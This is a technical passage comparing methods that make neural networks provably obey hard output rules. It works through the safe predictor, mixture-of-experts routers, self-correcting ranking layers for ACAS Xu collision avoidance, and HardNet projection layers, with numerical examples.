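The safe predictor closely resembles a mixture of experts, a design common in large AI models, in which a router gives several networks (the experts) different weights for each input. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual router, which learns a score for each expert and turns the scores into weights with softmax. Softmax weights are always positive, so this router can't give the unconstrained predictors the zero weight inside A_i that the proof needs.

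Suppose the two experts again return −1 and 0.2, and the router gives the constrained expert a weight of σ(10x), where σ without a subscript is the sigmoid function. At x = 0 each expert has half the weight, so the output is −0.4, and it stays below zero until x = 0.16. Moving the transition to the left would fix this case but wouldn't guarantee the constraint. Even if the unconstrained expert has a weight of only 0.001 at some x above 0, the average is negative whenever that expert's output is below −199.8, which the design doesn't prevent.

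He and colleagues measure how closely a softmax can approximate a sharp switch between the regions [−1, 0] and (0, 1]. Its average squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the largest score the router may use, and never reaches zero. At a fixed distance from the boundary, the error falls much faster. This may be accurate enough on average, but a hard rule must also hold right next to the boundary.

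Some routers do give exact zeros. A Top-K router keeps the K experts with the highest scores and sets all the other weights to zero, but the weights can jump when the selection changes. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposes a continuous alternative, which maps the list of scores to the nearest list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. With two experts, let t be the first expert's score minus the second's. If the scores differ by at least 1, the higher-scoring expert gets all the weight. Otherwise, the first expert's weight is (t + 1)/2.

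However, these zeros depend on learned scores, so a training update can shift them and give an unconstrained expert nonzero weight inside A_i. A guarantee requires tying the zeros to the constraint region. With sparsemax, one could do this by setting t = 2d/σ₁ − 1, where d is the distance to the region, instead of learning t. The unconstrained expert's weight would then be min(d/σ₁, 1), which is zero throughout the region and is just another proximity function.

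### When the weights add up to zero

The proof divides by the sum of the weights, so that sum must be positive. Mell and colleagues don't discuss this condition, but it holds if the constraint regions are closed, meaning that they include their own edges. For any input x, the sum includes the weight of the predictor for x's overlap pattern. Each region that contains x contributes a factor of 1 to that weight. Every other region is at a positive distance from x, because a point outside a closed set can't be arbitrarily close to it, and so contributes a positive factor. The weight is therefore positive.

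If a region doesn't include its edge, the sum can vanish. Let A₁ = [0, 1] and A₂ = (1, 2], where the round bracket excludes the number 1. No input lies in both, so pattern 11 doesn't occur and has no predictor. But A₂ contains points as close to 1 as one likes, so the distance from 1 to A₂ is zero, and both proximity functions are zero at x = 1. The three weights there are

w₀₀ = 0 · 0, w₁₀ = (1 − 0) · 0, w₀₁ = 0 · (1 − 0)

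and F(1) is 0/0. Just to the left of 1 the output is G₁₀, and just to the right it is G₀₁, so in general no value at x = 1 would close the gap. The two regions in the example of He and colleagues, [−1, 0] and (0, 1], are unproblematic for a mixture of experts but would cause the same failure at 0.

An excluded edge does no harm if every possible pattern has a predictor, because the weights then always add up to 1. Its only effect is that the model also satisfies the rule at the edge, because the distance there is zero.

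Mell and colleagues also give a condition for F to be continuous: all the predictors must be continuous, and no two constraint regions may intersect only on their boundaries. Stated in these words, the condition allows [0, 1] and (1, 2], which don't intersect at all, although F is undefined at x = 1. Their formula for the same condition excludes every pair for which

(A_i ∩ A_j) ⊂ (∂A_i ∪ ∂A_j)

where ∂A is the boundary of A. Read literally, this is too strict. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the formula excludes any two regions that don't overlap, even if they are far apart.

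Both versions exclude the closed intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2], which meet only at x = 1. F is still continuous there. Pattern 11 occurs only at that point but has its own predictor, so all four patterns are present and the weights add up to 1. The output approaches G₁₁(1) from both sides. If a designer left out G₁₁ to avoid training a predictor for a single point, F(1) would again be 0/0.

A simpler sufficient condition for F to be continuous is that all the constraint regions are closed and all the predictors are continuous. F is then one continuous function divided by another that is never zero.

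A continuous function can still have kinks. Mell and colleagues describe the functions they learn as smooth, but *Exact Boundary Enforcement Along Implicit Geometries for Physics-Informed, Deep Learning Problems* (2026) points out that an exact distance has a kink at any input that has two nearest points on the same boundary. For example, the distance to a region consisting of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] rises to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and then abruptly starts to fall. That paper replaces exact distances with approximate formulas because the equations it solves involve derivatives. An occasional kink does little harm in ordinary training, and a ReLU network already has many.

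### Rules that force a steep slope

Compatible rules can still demand very different outputs from neighbouring inputs. Suppose the output must be at most −1 for x between −1 and 0 and at least 1 for x between 0.01 and 1. The regions don't touch, so the rules don't contradict each other. But any continuous function that satisfies both must rise by at least 2 over an interval of 0.01, so on average its slope there is at least 200. In general, the steepest slope is at least

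(distance between the permitted sets) / (distance between the constraint regions)

This limit holds for every continuous model and every way of enforcing the rules. A sensor error of 0.01 can then turn one required output into the other. Only changing the specification helps, for example by widening the gap between the regions.

The safe predictor is somewhat steeper than the minimum. The slope midway between the regions is about 400 if the two constrained predictors return −1 and 1 and both proximity functions have σ₂ = 2 and the same σ₁, with σ₁ much larger than the gap. In this setting, the slope is about σ₂ times the minimum, so a σ₂ closer to 1 makes the transition gentler.

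Very small gaps also cause a numerical problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, the formula for ς returns exactly 0 at distances below about 0.00017. If two regions with incompatible rules are 0.0003 apart, both proximity functions are zero at the midpoint, and the weights sum to zero. Most numerical libraries have a function, usually named expm1, that avoids this error by computing e^z − 1 accurately when z is close to zero.

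### The cost of running every predictor

A predictor with zero weight doesn't need to run. In the example with two overlapping regions, only two of the four predictors have nonzero weight inside A₁ but outside A₂, and only one does in the overlap. Outside both regions, all four must run because 1 − ς_i is an exponential and never reaches zero, so the model is slowest where no rule applies. With 30 predictors, the model must run all 30 sets of final layers there, although they can share the output of the early layers.

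In practice, rounding helps. With σ₂ = 2, 32-bit arithmetic rounds ς_i to exactly 1 at distances beyond about 4.2σ₁, and a program could skip every predictor that includes rule i from there on. With a different proximity function, the weight would reach zero at a chosen distance by design. The simplest is a ramp:

ς_i(x) = min(d(x, A_i)/σ₁, 1)

This function is continuous and zero in A_i, so the theorem still holds. In the example with one rule, the model would run only G₀ at x = −2 and return exactly −1.

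Mathematicians use similar weights to study what networks can approximate. *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) defines a partition of unity as a set of functions that add up to 1 everywhere, each non-zero on only a small part of the domain. ReLU networks can represent such functions exactly, but for tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the paper proves only an approximate version. *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Encodable Weights in Smoothness Spaces* (2020) describes the ReLU versions as piecewise linear bumps. The ramp is also piecewise linear and built from ReLUs, since it equals ReLU(d/σ₁) − ReLU(d/σ₁ − 1).

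The ramp has kinks at both ends. Replacing t = min(d/σ₁, 1) with 3t² − 2t³ removes them and keeps the exact zeros. But examples beyond the ramp no longer train the constrained predictor or σ₁, so a ramp that starts too narrow may stay that way. Mell and colleagues planned to explore other proximity functions but report results only for the exponential one.

### What the safe predictor can approximate

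A hard constraint can make it harder for a model to fit its target. In the example with one rule, suppose the correct output is −1 for all negative x. At x = −0.5, where G₀ has 22 percent of the weight, the model can return −1 only if G₀ drops to −5.2. At x = −0.1, G₀ would have to be about −120. A smaller σ₁ shrinks the affected zone but makes the transition steeper. With σ₂ = 2, blending can change the output per unit of x by up to 0.86/σ₁ times the difference between the two predictors, which is 103 for σ₁ = 0.01.

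This target is an extreme case because it jumps at the edge, which no continuous model can match. Mell and colleagues don't prove that a large enough safe predictor can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function that obeys the rules. For one rule whose permitted set is an interval, the argument could go as follows.

Let f be a continuous target on a closed and bounded set of inputs, with f(x) in B for every x in the closed region A, and let ε be a small error. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on such a set, as long as its activation function is not a polynomial. So there is a G₀ within ε of f everywhere. There is also a G₁ within ε of f inside A, which we can construct by shifting the target values slightly away from the limits of the interval, converting them into the raw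 numbers that the scaled sigmoid would need, and approximating those numbers with a network.

Outside A, f may leave the interval, and G₁ cannot match it there. But f and G₁ are both continuous, so there is some distance η over which neither changes by more than ε. G₁ is therefore within 3ε of f up to a distance η from A. If σ₁ is small enough, G₁ has almost no weight beyond η. With σ₂ = 2, for example, σ₁ = 0.38η limits that weight to 0.1 percent, and a smaller σ₁ reduces it further. The error is then at most ε inside A, at most 3ε in the blending zone, and little more than ε farther out. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the safe predictor can approximate f as closely as desired.

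The blending zone has to be narrow, but the output doesn't have to be steep there, because both predictors are close to f near the edge of A. They are therefore close to each other, and blending them changes the output very little. With several rules, one would have to repeat this argument for every pattern that has weight near a given input and also account for the missing patterns in the sum.

A mixture of experts gets some of its flexibility from its router. An earlier theorem, which He and colleagues cite, shows that a softmax mixture of constants can approximate any continuous function, given enough experts. A safe predictor made of constants can't do this. The specification determines the number of predictors and the geometry of the regions largely determines their weights, so the flexibility has to come from the networks inside the predictors.

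Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, do prove an approximation theorem for a different convex combination. They use two networks, a task network T trained for accuracy and a safe network S whose outputs always meet the constraints:

F(x) = (1 − α) · T(x) + α · S(x)

Here α is the smallest weight for which F(x) satisfies every inequality. If T returns 47 °C, S returns 35 °C and the limit is 43 °C, then α is 4/12, or one third, and the water comes out at exactly 43 °C. If T's output already satisfies the constraints, α is zero and the output is unchanged. This blend depends on how far T's output is outside the permitted set, whereas the safe predictor's blend depends on how close the input is to a constraint region, so it can change outputs that no rule forbids.

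The method of Constante Flores and colleagues also takes less compute to run. In their main version, S is a linear function of the input, so it adds little to the compute needed for T, and the number of networks doesn't grow with the number of constraints. But the coefficients of the inequalities must vary linearly with the input, so the method doesn't directly cover a rule that applies only inside a region. Min and Azizan (2024) likewise prove an approximation theorem for HardNet, which uses a projection layer.

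### Two synthetic examples

Mell and colleagues first test the safe predictor on two small invented problems. One has a single input and a single output, and requires y to be positive whenever x is positive. The ordinary network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU units. In the safe version, two predictors share a hidden layer of the same size but have separate output layers. This raises the number of parameters from 31 to 44, counting σ₁ and σ₂.

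The ordinary network breaks the rule for positive inputs close to zero, where it returns negative values. The safe predictor obeys the rule and changes smoothly from G₀ to G₁, and away from the constraint region it behaves much like the ordinary network. The region x > 0 excludes its edge, but this does no harm here because there are only two patterns and both have a predictor, so the weights add up to 1 at x = 0.

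In the other problem, the earlier example with two overlapping regions, the safe predictor again obeys both rules. Mell and colleagues describe its transition at the edges of the regions as smooth but quick. This fits the approximation argument, in which a narrow blending zone lets the unconstrained predictor follow the target almost up to the edge.

The theorem already implies that the safe predictor has no violations, so the experiments mainly test whether it still fits the data. The paper shows the fit in plots but reports no error values. The plots show that training works on two easy problems, but a small loss of accuracy would not be visible in them.

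## Requirements on which score is highest

The safe predictor requires every permitted set to be convex, but many rules for systems that choose among several options fail this requirement. In collision avoidance, a typical rule forbids an advisory in certain states, so its score there must stay below the highest:

x ∈ A_i ⇒ F_i(x) < max_j F_j(x)

Here F_i(x) is the score of option i, and A_i is the region in which the rule forbids that option.

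### Why the permitted set is not convex

Averaging two sets of scores that obey a rule about which option scores highest can produce scores that break it. Suppose there are three options and the rule forbids the first from scoring highest. The scores (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both obey the rule, but their average is (1, 1, 1), where the first option ties for highest. The scores (1, 1.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1.5) also obey it, but their average is (1, 0.75, 0.75), so the first option wins. Similarly, with an intruder straight ahead, one predictor might favour a left turn and another a right turn, while both rank "clear of conflict" second. Averaging their scores could then rank "clear of conflict" first, and the aircraft would fly straight on.

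The rule that option i must not score highest is met when option i scores below at least one other option. Each such comparison defines a half-space, which is convex, but the union of several half-spaces generally isn't. With only two options, there is a single comparison, so the set of allowed scores is convex.

The permitted set is still connected. For example, the path from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 2) to (1, 0, 2) stays within it. A continuous model can therefore change its preferred option while obeying the rule. But a weighted average of two permitted outputs lies on the straight line between them, which may leave the set.

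### Forcing the forbidden option into last place

Mell and colleagues replace the rule with a stricter one that is convex: the forbidden option must have the lowest score. This set is convex because it requires y_i ≤ y_j for every j, and an intersection of half-spaces is always convex. Each constrained predictor computes raw scores z and then overwrites every forbidden score with

y_i = min_j z_j − ε

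where ε is 0.0001 in their experiments. Raw scores of (1, 2, 0) become (−0.0001, 2, 0). If the rules forbid two options, both receive the same value and tie for last place.

The paper doesn't spell out why a blend of such predictors meets the original rule, but the argument is short. Suppose the rules forbid option i at x and allow at least one option k. By the blending theorem's argument, only predictors that forbid i have any weight at x. In each of them option i has the lowest score, so y_i ≤ y_k. This leaves a tie possible, because some of these predictors may also forbid k if x is close to k's region. But the predictor for x's own overlap pattern allows k, so its scores satisfy y_i ≤ y_k − ε. Let w be that predictor's share of the weight, which is positive if the constraint regions are closed. Averaging gives

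F_i(x) ≤ F_k(x) − wε < F_k(x) ≤ max_j F_j(x)

so option i does not have the highest score.

The stricter rule doesn't limit which allowed option can win, but it distorts the scores. This matters in ACAS X, which averages the scores over several possible states. Suppose the sensors leave an 80 percent chance of a state where "clear of conflict" scores 10 and a left turn scores 8, and a 20 percent chance of a state where "clear of conflict" is forbidden. In the second state, the table gives "clear of conflict" 5, the left turn 6 and the right turn −20. The table's averages are then 9 for "clear of conflict" and 7.6 for the left turn. The replacement lowers the 5 to just below −20, which drops the average for "clear of conflict" to about 4, so the system orders a left turn that the table would not have ordered.

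The same averaging also gives the replacement an advantage. If every possible state forbids an option, that option is last in each state and stays last in the average, as long as at least one state allows another option. The original rule doesn't guarantee this. If two states both forbid the first of three options, a network could obey the rule by scoring the options (1, 2, 0) in one state and (1, 0, 2) in the other, but the averaged scores would be a three-way tie.

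### When the rules forbid every option

When every option is forbidden, no output can meet the original rule, because some option always has the highest score. The replacement hides this contradiction because the predictor for that pattern makes all the scores equal, so each option counts as lowest. The compatibility check passes, because equal scores lie in all the permitted sets, and the theorem holds. But the output is meaningless, and which advisory the system issues depends on how the program breaks ties. Many numerical libraries return the first of several equal maxima, which would be "clear of conflict" if that advisory comes first in the list. The plot that Mell and colleagues give for the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute includes states with no safeable advisory, so this case does arise.

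Very close to such a region, the predictor with equal scores has almost all the weight, so the best allowed option's lead shrinks towards zero. If that option leads by 5 in its own predictor, and that predictor has a weight of 0.00000001, the option leads by 0.00000005 in the blend. For scores around 1, 32-bit arithmetic can round this to a tie. A designer should therefore check separately whether all the constraint regions share an input, and decide what the system should do there.

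### Naming one allowed option

A looser convex rule requires the forbidden option to score below one particular option k, which the designer names in advance:

y_i ≤ y_k − ε

The table shows how the three rules treat some outputs when the first option is forbidden and the designer has named the second. The last column ignores the small margin ε.

| Scores | First is not highest | First is lowest, ties allowed | First is below second |
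|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| (1, 2, 0) | obeys | breaks | obeys |
| (1, 0, 2) | obeys | breaks | breaks |
| (1, 1, 1) | breaks | obeys | breaks |

A predictor can enforce the looser rule by setting y_i = min(z_i, z_k − ε), which leaves (1, 2, 0) unchanged. It can still choose any allowed option, since it can always lower the forbidden score far enough. The blend keeps the full margin ε because every predictor with nonzero weight satisfies the same inequality.

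In exchange, the designer has to choose the names consistently. If "climb" must score below "descend" in one region and "descend" below "climb" in another, the two rules contradict each other wherever the regions overlap. This strictness helps where all options are forbidden. Each option must then score below the one named for it, and following these names eventually leads back to an earlier option, which would have to score below itself. The compatibility check finds this contradiction before training, whereas under the lowest-score rule it goes undetected.

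### Self-correcting networks

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, enforce the original rule without a convex replacement. They attach a final layer that reorders a network's scores whenever the scores break a rule. Each rule, called a "safe-ordering constraint", has a condition on the input that a program must be able to check and a requirement on the output, built from comparisons such as y₀ < y₁ joined by "and" and "or". Nine of the ten standard rules for the ACAS Xu networks have this form. The tenth limits the value of a score, not the order of the scores.

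One of the nine covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. It applies if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the two headings are nearly opposite, and both aircraft are fast (at least 980 feet per second for the own aircraft and 960 for the intruder). "Clear of conflict" must then not have the highest score. Suppose the network gives "clear of conflict" 500, weak left 300, weak right 450, strong left 100 and strong right 200. The layer proceeds as follows:

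1. It checks the scores against all rules that apply to this input. If they obeyed every rule, it would return them unchanged. Here "clear of conflict" is highest, so it continues.
2. It combines the requirements into a list of alternatives, each a group of comparisons that must all hold. Here there are four, with one comparison each: "clear of conflict" below weak left, below weak right, below strong left or below strong right.
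3. It moves to the front any alternatives that would let the network's top choice stay on top. Here there are none.
4. It turns each alternative into a graph, with an arrow from the higher option to the lower one in every comparison. A cycle would mean that an option has to score below itself, so the layer takes the first alternative without a cycle. Suppose this is "clear of conflict" below weak right.
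5. It sorts the options into an order that follows the arrows, with the original top choice first if possible, and hands out the original scores from highest to lowest. In one valid order, weak right receives 500, "clear of conflict" receives 450, and the other three keep their scores.

The result obeys the rules because every comparison in the chosen alternative puts one option ahead of another in the order, and the option ahead gets the higher score. All scores must differ, so the layer must first break any exact ties. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, and the layer can be added to a trained network without retraining.

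The published version, *Self-correcting Neural Networks for Safe Classification* (2022), also proves that the layer keeps the network's top choice whenever some permitted order has that option on top. This matters for another ACAS Xu rule, under which "clear of conflict" must not have the *lowest* score when the intruder is distant and much slower. In the paper's example, the scores in the same order as before are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the layer changes them to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. "Clear of conflict" is no longer last, and weak left is still the top choice. Swapping just the 100 and the 140 would have been enough.

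If the rules never forbid the correct option, the layer keeps every correct top choice, so the corrected network is at least as accurate as the original. When the rules do forbid the top choice, the proof doesn't determine which option replaces it. In the head-on example, the proof would allow strong left, which the network ranked last. The layer uses a heuristic to preserve the original order, but this isn't guaranteed to work.

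If every alternative contains a cycle, no order satisfies the rules. The layer then abstains, and only then, by returning a special symbol instead of scores. For example, if one rule requires y₀ < y₁ for x ≤ 0.5 and another requires y₁ < y₀ for x ≥ 0.5, the layer abstains at x = 0.5 and its scores satisfy the rules everywhere else. It would also abstain if the rules forbade all five advisories, which is more informative than returning five equal scores. But Leino and colleagues say that a system like ACAS Xu can't simply abort in flight, so its designers would still have to specify a fallback.

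When rules only forbid options, a simpler method is to issue the highest-scoring allowed advisory, which needs no search. The correcting layer is more useful when rules also concern the lower ranks, or when another program uses the whole list of scores. Unlike the safe predictor, the correcting layer can make the scores jump at the edge of a region, although the advisory itself switches abruptly with either method.

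### Speed and accuracy

Leino and colleagues measured how much time the layer adds per input on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card and a 4.2 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. It added 0.26 milliseconds for the ACAS Xu networks and about half a millisecond for a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it added 0.77 milliseconds to a network with about 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to one with about 24 million, so the added time hardly depends on the size of the network. It can be large relative to the network's own running time, up to a factor of about 12 for the smaller image network. The tests don't show how long the layer would take on an aircraft's computer.

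In the ACAS Xu test, 36 of the 45 original networks broke at least one rule. The layer made all 45 safe and left their accuracy at 100 percent. ART, a training method that adds rule violations to the loss, also made all 45 safe, but their accuracy was about 94 percent. The original training data are not public, so the test labels came from the original networks, which scored 100 percent by definition. The layer did not have to change the top choice at any of the 5,000 random test points for each network. This shows that the layer rarely changes a network's top choice, but not how well the corrected networks agree with the lookup table.

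The vehicle test had 500 rules, each requiring local robustness around one input. The original network provably satisfied 328 of them, and ART satisfied 481. The corrected network satisfied all 500 and kept the original accuracy of 99.9 percent. In the photograph test, the rules required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group, such as five kinds of tree. The original network broke them on about 98 percent of inputs. The layer removed every violation without losing accuracy, because it only had to rearrange the lower ranks.

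The worst case is much slower. Deciding whether any order satisfies an arbitrary combination of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all such problems. The correcting layer may have to check as many combinations as the product of the numbers of alternatives for each rule. Four active rules with four alternatives each give up to 256 combinations, and ten such rules give up to about a million. In tests with random rules, neither more rules nor more alternatives per rule slowed the layer much, because it stops at the first combination that works. A system with a fixed time limit would still need a bound for its own rules. Rules that only forbid options avoid this problem, because giving any allowed option the highest score satisfies all of them.

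### Layers for other "or" rules

Many "or" rules concern the values of outputs rather than their order. For example, the water in the heater's storage tank must be below 20 °C or above 60 °C. Unlike the permitted set for "not highest", this one has two separate parts. If a continuous model outputs 15 °C at one input and 65 °C at another, it must output 40 °C somewhere on the line between them. If the rule applies along that whole line, a model that uses both temperature ranges must be discontinuous.

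*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) gives each alternative in a rule its own output formula. For the rule x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2, the formulas are g(z) + 2 and −g(−z) − 2, where g is a function that never returns a negative number. A separate variable selects one of the formulas, each of which obeys the rule. Training weights each branch's loss by the branch's probability but never averages the branches' outputs, which could produce a forbidden value between −2 and 2. This version applies the same rules to every input, so it doesn't cover a rule that holds only for inputs in a certain region.

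*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which handles any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The layer adjusts the outputs one at a time in an order that the user chooses, moving each to the nearest value that still leaves a permitted value for the later ones. For the tank, it would turn 35 °C into 20 °C and 45 °C into 60 °C. To determine which values are suitable, it uses implied rules derived before training. For example, x₅ ≥ x₁ and x₅ ≤ x₄ imply x₁ ≤ x₄. Deriving these rules also reveals any contradictions, but the number of derived rules can become very large.

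The layer's output always obeys the rules if they can all be satisfied at once. It is the nearest permitted output only for the chosen order, so another order may give a smaller overall change. Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer with five generators of synthetic tables on five datasets. Without the layer, more than half of the generated rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations, including five in which every row did. With it, no row broke a rule, and generating 1,000 rows took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 without it.

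*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) divides the permitted set into convex pieces, which may change with the input. A second network estimates the distance from the raw output to each piece, and a layer moves the output to the nearest point of the piece with the smallest estimate. A bad estimate can select a piece that is farther away, but the output still lands in the permitted set however badly the second network is trained, provided that at least one piece is non-empty. The paper leaves the effects of abrupt switching between pieces to future work.

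For a "not highest" rule, the pieces would be the half-spaces y_i ≤ y_k − ε. If the first option is forbidden and the scores are (5, 4, 1), the nearest permitted point is almost exactly (4.5, 4.5, 1), with the second option ahead by ε. A tiny later change to the scores, such as averaging over uncertain states, could reverse the order, so a designer who uses this method in a collision avoidance system should choose a larger ε.

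*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) enforces rules that apply only in certain input regions and may contain an "or". Its layer uses linear programming to find the nearest permitted output. Suppose y must lie between 0 and 10, the rule is y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 7, and the network returns 4.5. Filling the gap between the two intervals would make the set convex but would also permit 4.5. The layer therefore adds a second coordinate η, which must be at least the distance from y to 4.5, before taking the smallest convex set that contains both parts. At the edges of the gap, the smallest permitted η is 1.5 (at y = 3) and 2.5 (at y = 7). The bottom of the filled gap is the straight line between these two points, so minimising η gives y = 3, which obeys the rule.

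If the network returns exactly 5, both edges of the gap are 2 away and the line between them is flat, so every y from 3 to 7 minimises η. The guarantee therefore requires a solver that returns a corner of the set, as the standard simplex method does. A solver that returned the middle of the line would output the forbidden value 5.

On a simulated cooling task, this layer took 28.62 milliseconds per input, compared with less than a microsecond for the ordinary network. A faster version that fills the gaps for each rule separately took 25.03 milliseconds but has no general guarantee. The exact version considers combinations of alternatives from all active rules, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. In a second test, which classified cells by their gene activity, some of the experts' rules contradicted each other. In those cases, Pal and Li used the network's raw output and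 excluded the cases from the reported rule satisfaction.

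## Projection layers for permitted sets that change with the input

A projection layer needs only one network, whereas the safe predictor needs separate final layers for every overlap pattern. The network computes unconstrained outputs z, and a fixed final layer then moves z into the permitted set for the current input, usually to the nearest point. The set can differ from one input to the next, so this design also covers limits that vary continuously, such as a speed limit that falls as a robot approaches a wall. The safe predictor can't express such a limit exactly, because each of its constraint regions has one fixed permitted set.

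### One linear inequality

Suppose the rule is a·y ≤ b, where a and b may depend on the input x. If z satisfies the rule, the layer returns z. Otherwise the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary a·y = b. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here means in the direction −a, so the corrected output is z − t·a for some positive t. Putting this into a·y = b gives

a·z − t‖a‖² = b, so t = (a·z − b)/‖a‖²

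where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. A ReLU covers both cases in one formula:

P(z) = z − a · ReLU(a·z − b)/‖a‖²

Min and Azizan, who developed HardNet, illustrate the formula with the rule y₁ ≥ x·y₂, for which a = [−1; x] and b = 0. At x = 1, the raw output [3; 5] breaks the rule by a·z = −3 + 5 = 2. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, t = 1, and the layer returns [3; 5] − [−1; 1] = [4; 4]. At x = 2, where the rule is stricter, the same raw output gives t = 7/5 = 1.4 and a corrected output of [4.4; 2.2].

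With one output, the formula is a clamp. If the heater's limit is 43 °C and the network returns 47, the layer returns 43.

### Several inequalities at once

HardNet-Aff, the version of HardNet for linear rules, handles rules of the form

b^l(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ b^u(x)

Each row of the matrix A(x) contains the coefficients of one rule, and b^l and b^u contain the lower and upper limits. An infinite limit makes a rule one-sided, and two equal limits make it an equation. The layer computes

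P(z) = z + A⁺ · [ReLU(b^l − Az) − ReLU(Az − b^u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Because A times A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by A gives

A·P(z) = Az + ReLU(b^l − Az) − ReLU(Az − b^u)

Each row of Az that is too low therefore rises to its lower limit, each row that is too high falls to its upper limit, and the others stay the same. The output then satisfies every rule, whatever the network's weights are.

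This requires that, at every input x, some output satisfies all the rules and A(x) has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Without full rank, the inverse in A⁺ does not exist. Full rank also means that A(x) can't have more rows than the model has outputs, so a model with five outputs can have at most five two-sided rules, or ten inequalities. When A(x) has full rank, Ay can take any value, so some output satisfies all the rules whenever no lower limit is above its upper limit.

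With several rules, HardNet-Aff doesn't always return the nearest permitted point. Suppose a heater's first element may draw at most 1 kW and its two elements together at most 2 kW, and the network outputs y₁ = 1 kW and y₂ = 3 kW. The first rule already holds, so the layer keeps y₁ at 1 and cuts y₂ to 1, moving the output a distance of 2. The nearest permitted point is (0, 2), which is 1.41 away.

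The difference is much larger when two rows are nearly parallel. For the rules y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 0, the raw output (0, 1) breaks the second by 0.01. HardNet-Aff has to keep y₁ at 0, so it moves y₂ from 1 to 0, although lowering y₁ by about 0.01 would satisfy both rules.

### What the approximation theorem requires

Min and Azizan prove that the layer doesn't limit which permitted functions a network can approximate. The proof requires a closed and bounded input set on which the two assumptions hold and A(x) is continuous. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in a class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in it that obeys the rules. The class can be the continuous functions, with the error measured at the worst input, or a broader class, with the error averaged over inputs. For the averaged version, ReLU networks are sufficient if their layers have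 at least max(n_in + 1, n_out) units, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof compares the error before and after the correction. Let f be a target that obeys the rules and g the network's raw output. Since f is within the limits, g can exceed them only to the extent that it differs from f. This leads to

‖f − P(g)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖·‖A‖) · ‖f − g‖

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Continuity keeps the factor in brackets below some fixed number, so a small enough raw error makes the corrected error as small as desired. In the example with nearly parallel rows, the factor is about 400. The bound allows for a large loss of accuracy there, even though the theorem still holds.

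For general convex sets, HardNet-Cvx uses an optimisation solver to find the nearest permitted point. Moving an output to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it farther from a permitted target, so the factor is 1. However, the projection is only as accurate as the solver's solution. Both theorems describe which functions the network can approximate with some choice of weights, but training may not find those weights.

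### A test with piecewise limits

To test HardNet-Aff, Min and Azizan used a function of one input, x, between −2 and 2. They divided this range into four pieces, each with its own upper or lower limit on the output that changes with x. In the main experiment, all 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2. A second experiment drew them from the whole range. They compared HardNet-Aff with a plain network, a network with a penalty for violations, and DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations through a series of gradient steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

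| Method | Squared error, central data | Largest violation, central data | Squared error, full-range data | Largest violation, full-range data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet-Aff | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

HardNet-Aff was far more accurate where data were missing, but the limits it was given there were close to the target values. At x = 2 the target is −2 and the upper limit is −1.5, and at x = −2 the target and the lower limit are both 5. With data from the whole range, HardNet-Aff had no accuracy advantage, although it was still the only method without violations. It took 0.88 milliseconds to process the test points, compared with 0.14 for the plain network.

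The theorem as stated doesn't cover this experiment, because A(x) jumps between 1 and −1 where the pieces meet. It jumps because Min and Azizan wrote an upper limit as y ≤ b and a lower limit as −y ≤ b. The proof still works, since with a single output ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖ is 1 in both cases. Min and Azizan could also have avoided the jump by keeping A at 1 and changing only the limits.

### Region rules and their edges

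A rule that applies only in a region of the input space fits the same form. For the child-lock rule, A is 1, and the limits are 30 and 43 when the lock is on, or −∞ and +∞ when it is off. The layer clamps the output for inputs inside the region and leaves it unchanged for inputs outside, whereas the safe predictor's blend also alters outputs for inputs near the region.

In the earlier example, y must be between 0.7 and 1 in one region and between 0.5 and 0.8 in a second region that overlaps it. Writing these limits as two rows would give A two identical rows in the overlap, which breaks the rank condition. The designer can instead use one row with the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit that apply, which are 0.7 and 0.8 in the overlap. The layer has no trainable weights, so the model needs only the ordinary network's 501 parameters, compared with 2,244 for the safe predictor.

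For rules about scores, the rank condition limits which convex replacement a designer can use. Suppose two of nine advisories are forbidden. Requiring both to score no higher than any of the seven allowed ones gives 14 inequalities for nine outputs, so HardNet-Aff doesn't apply. The looser replacement, which requires each forbidden advisory to score below one named advisory, gives only two inequalities. In general, the rows for these inequalities are linearly independent unless the requirements form a cycle, such as A below B and B below A, in which case the rules contradict each other anyway.

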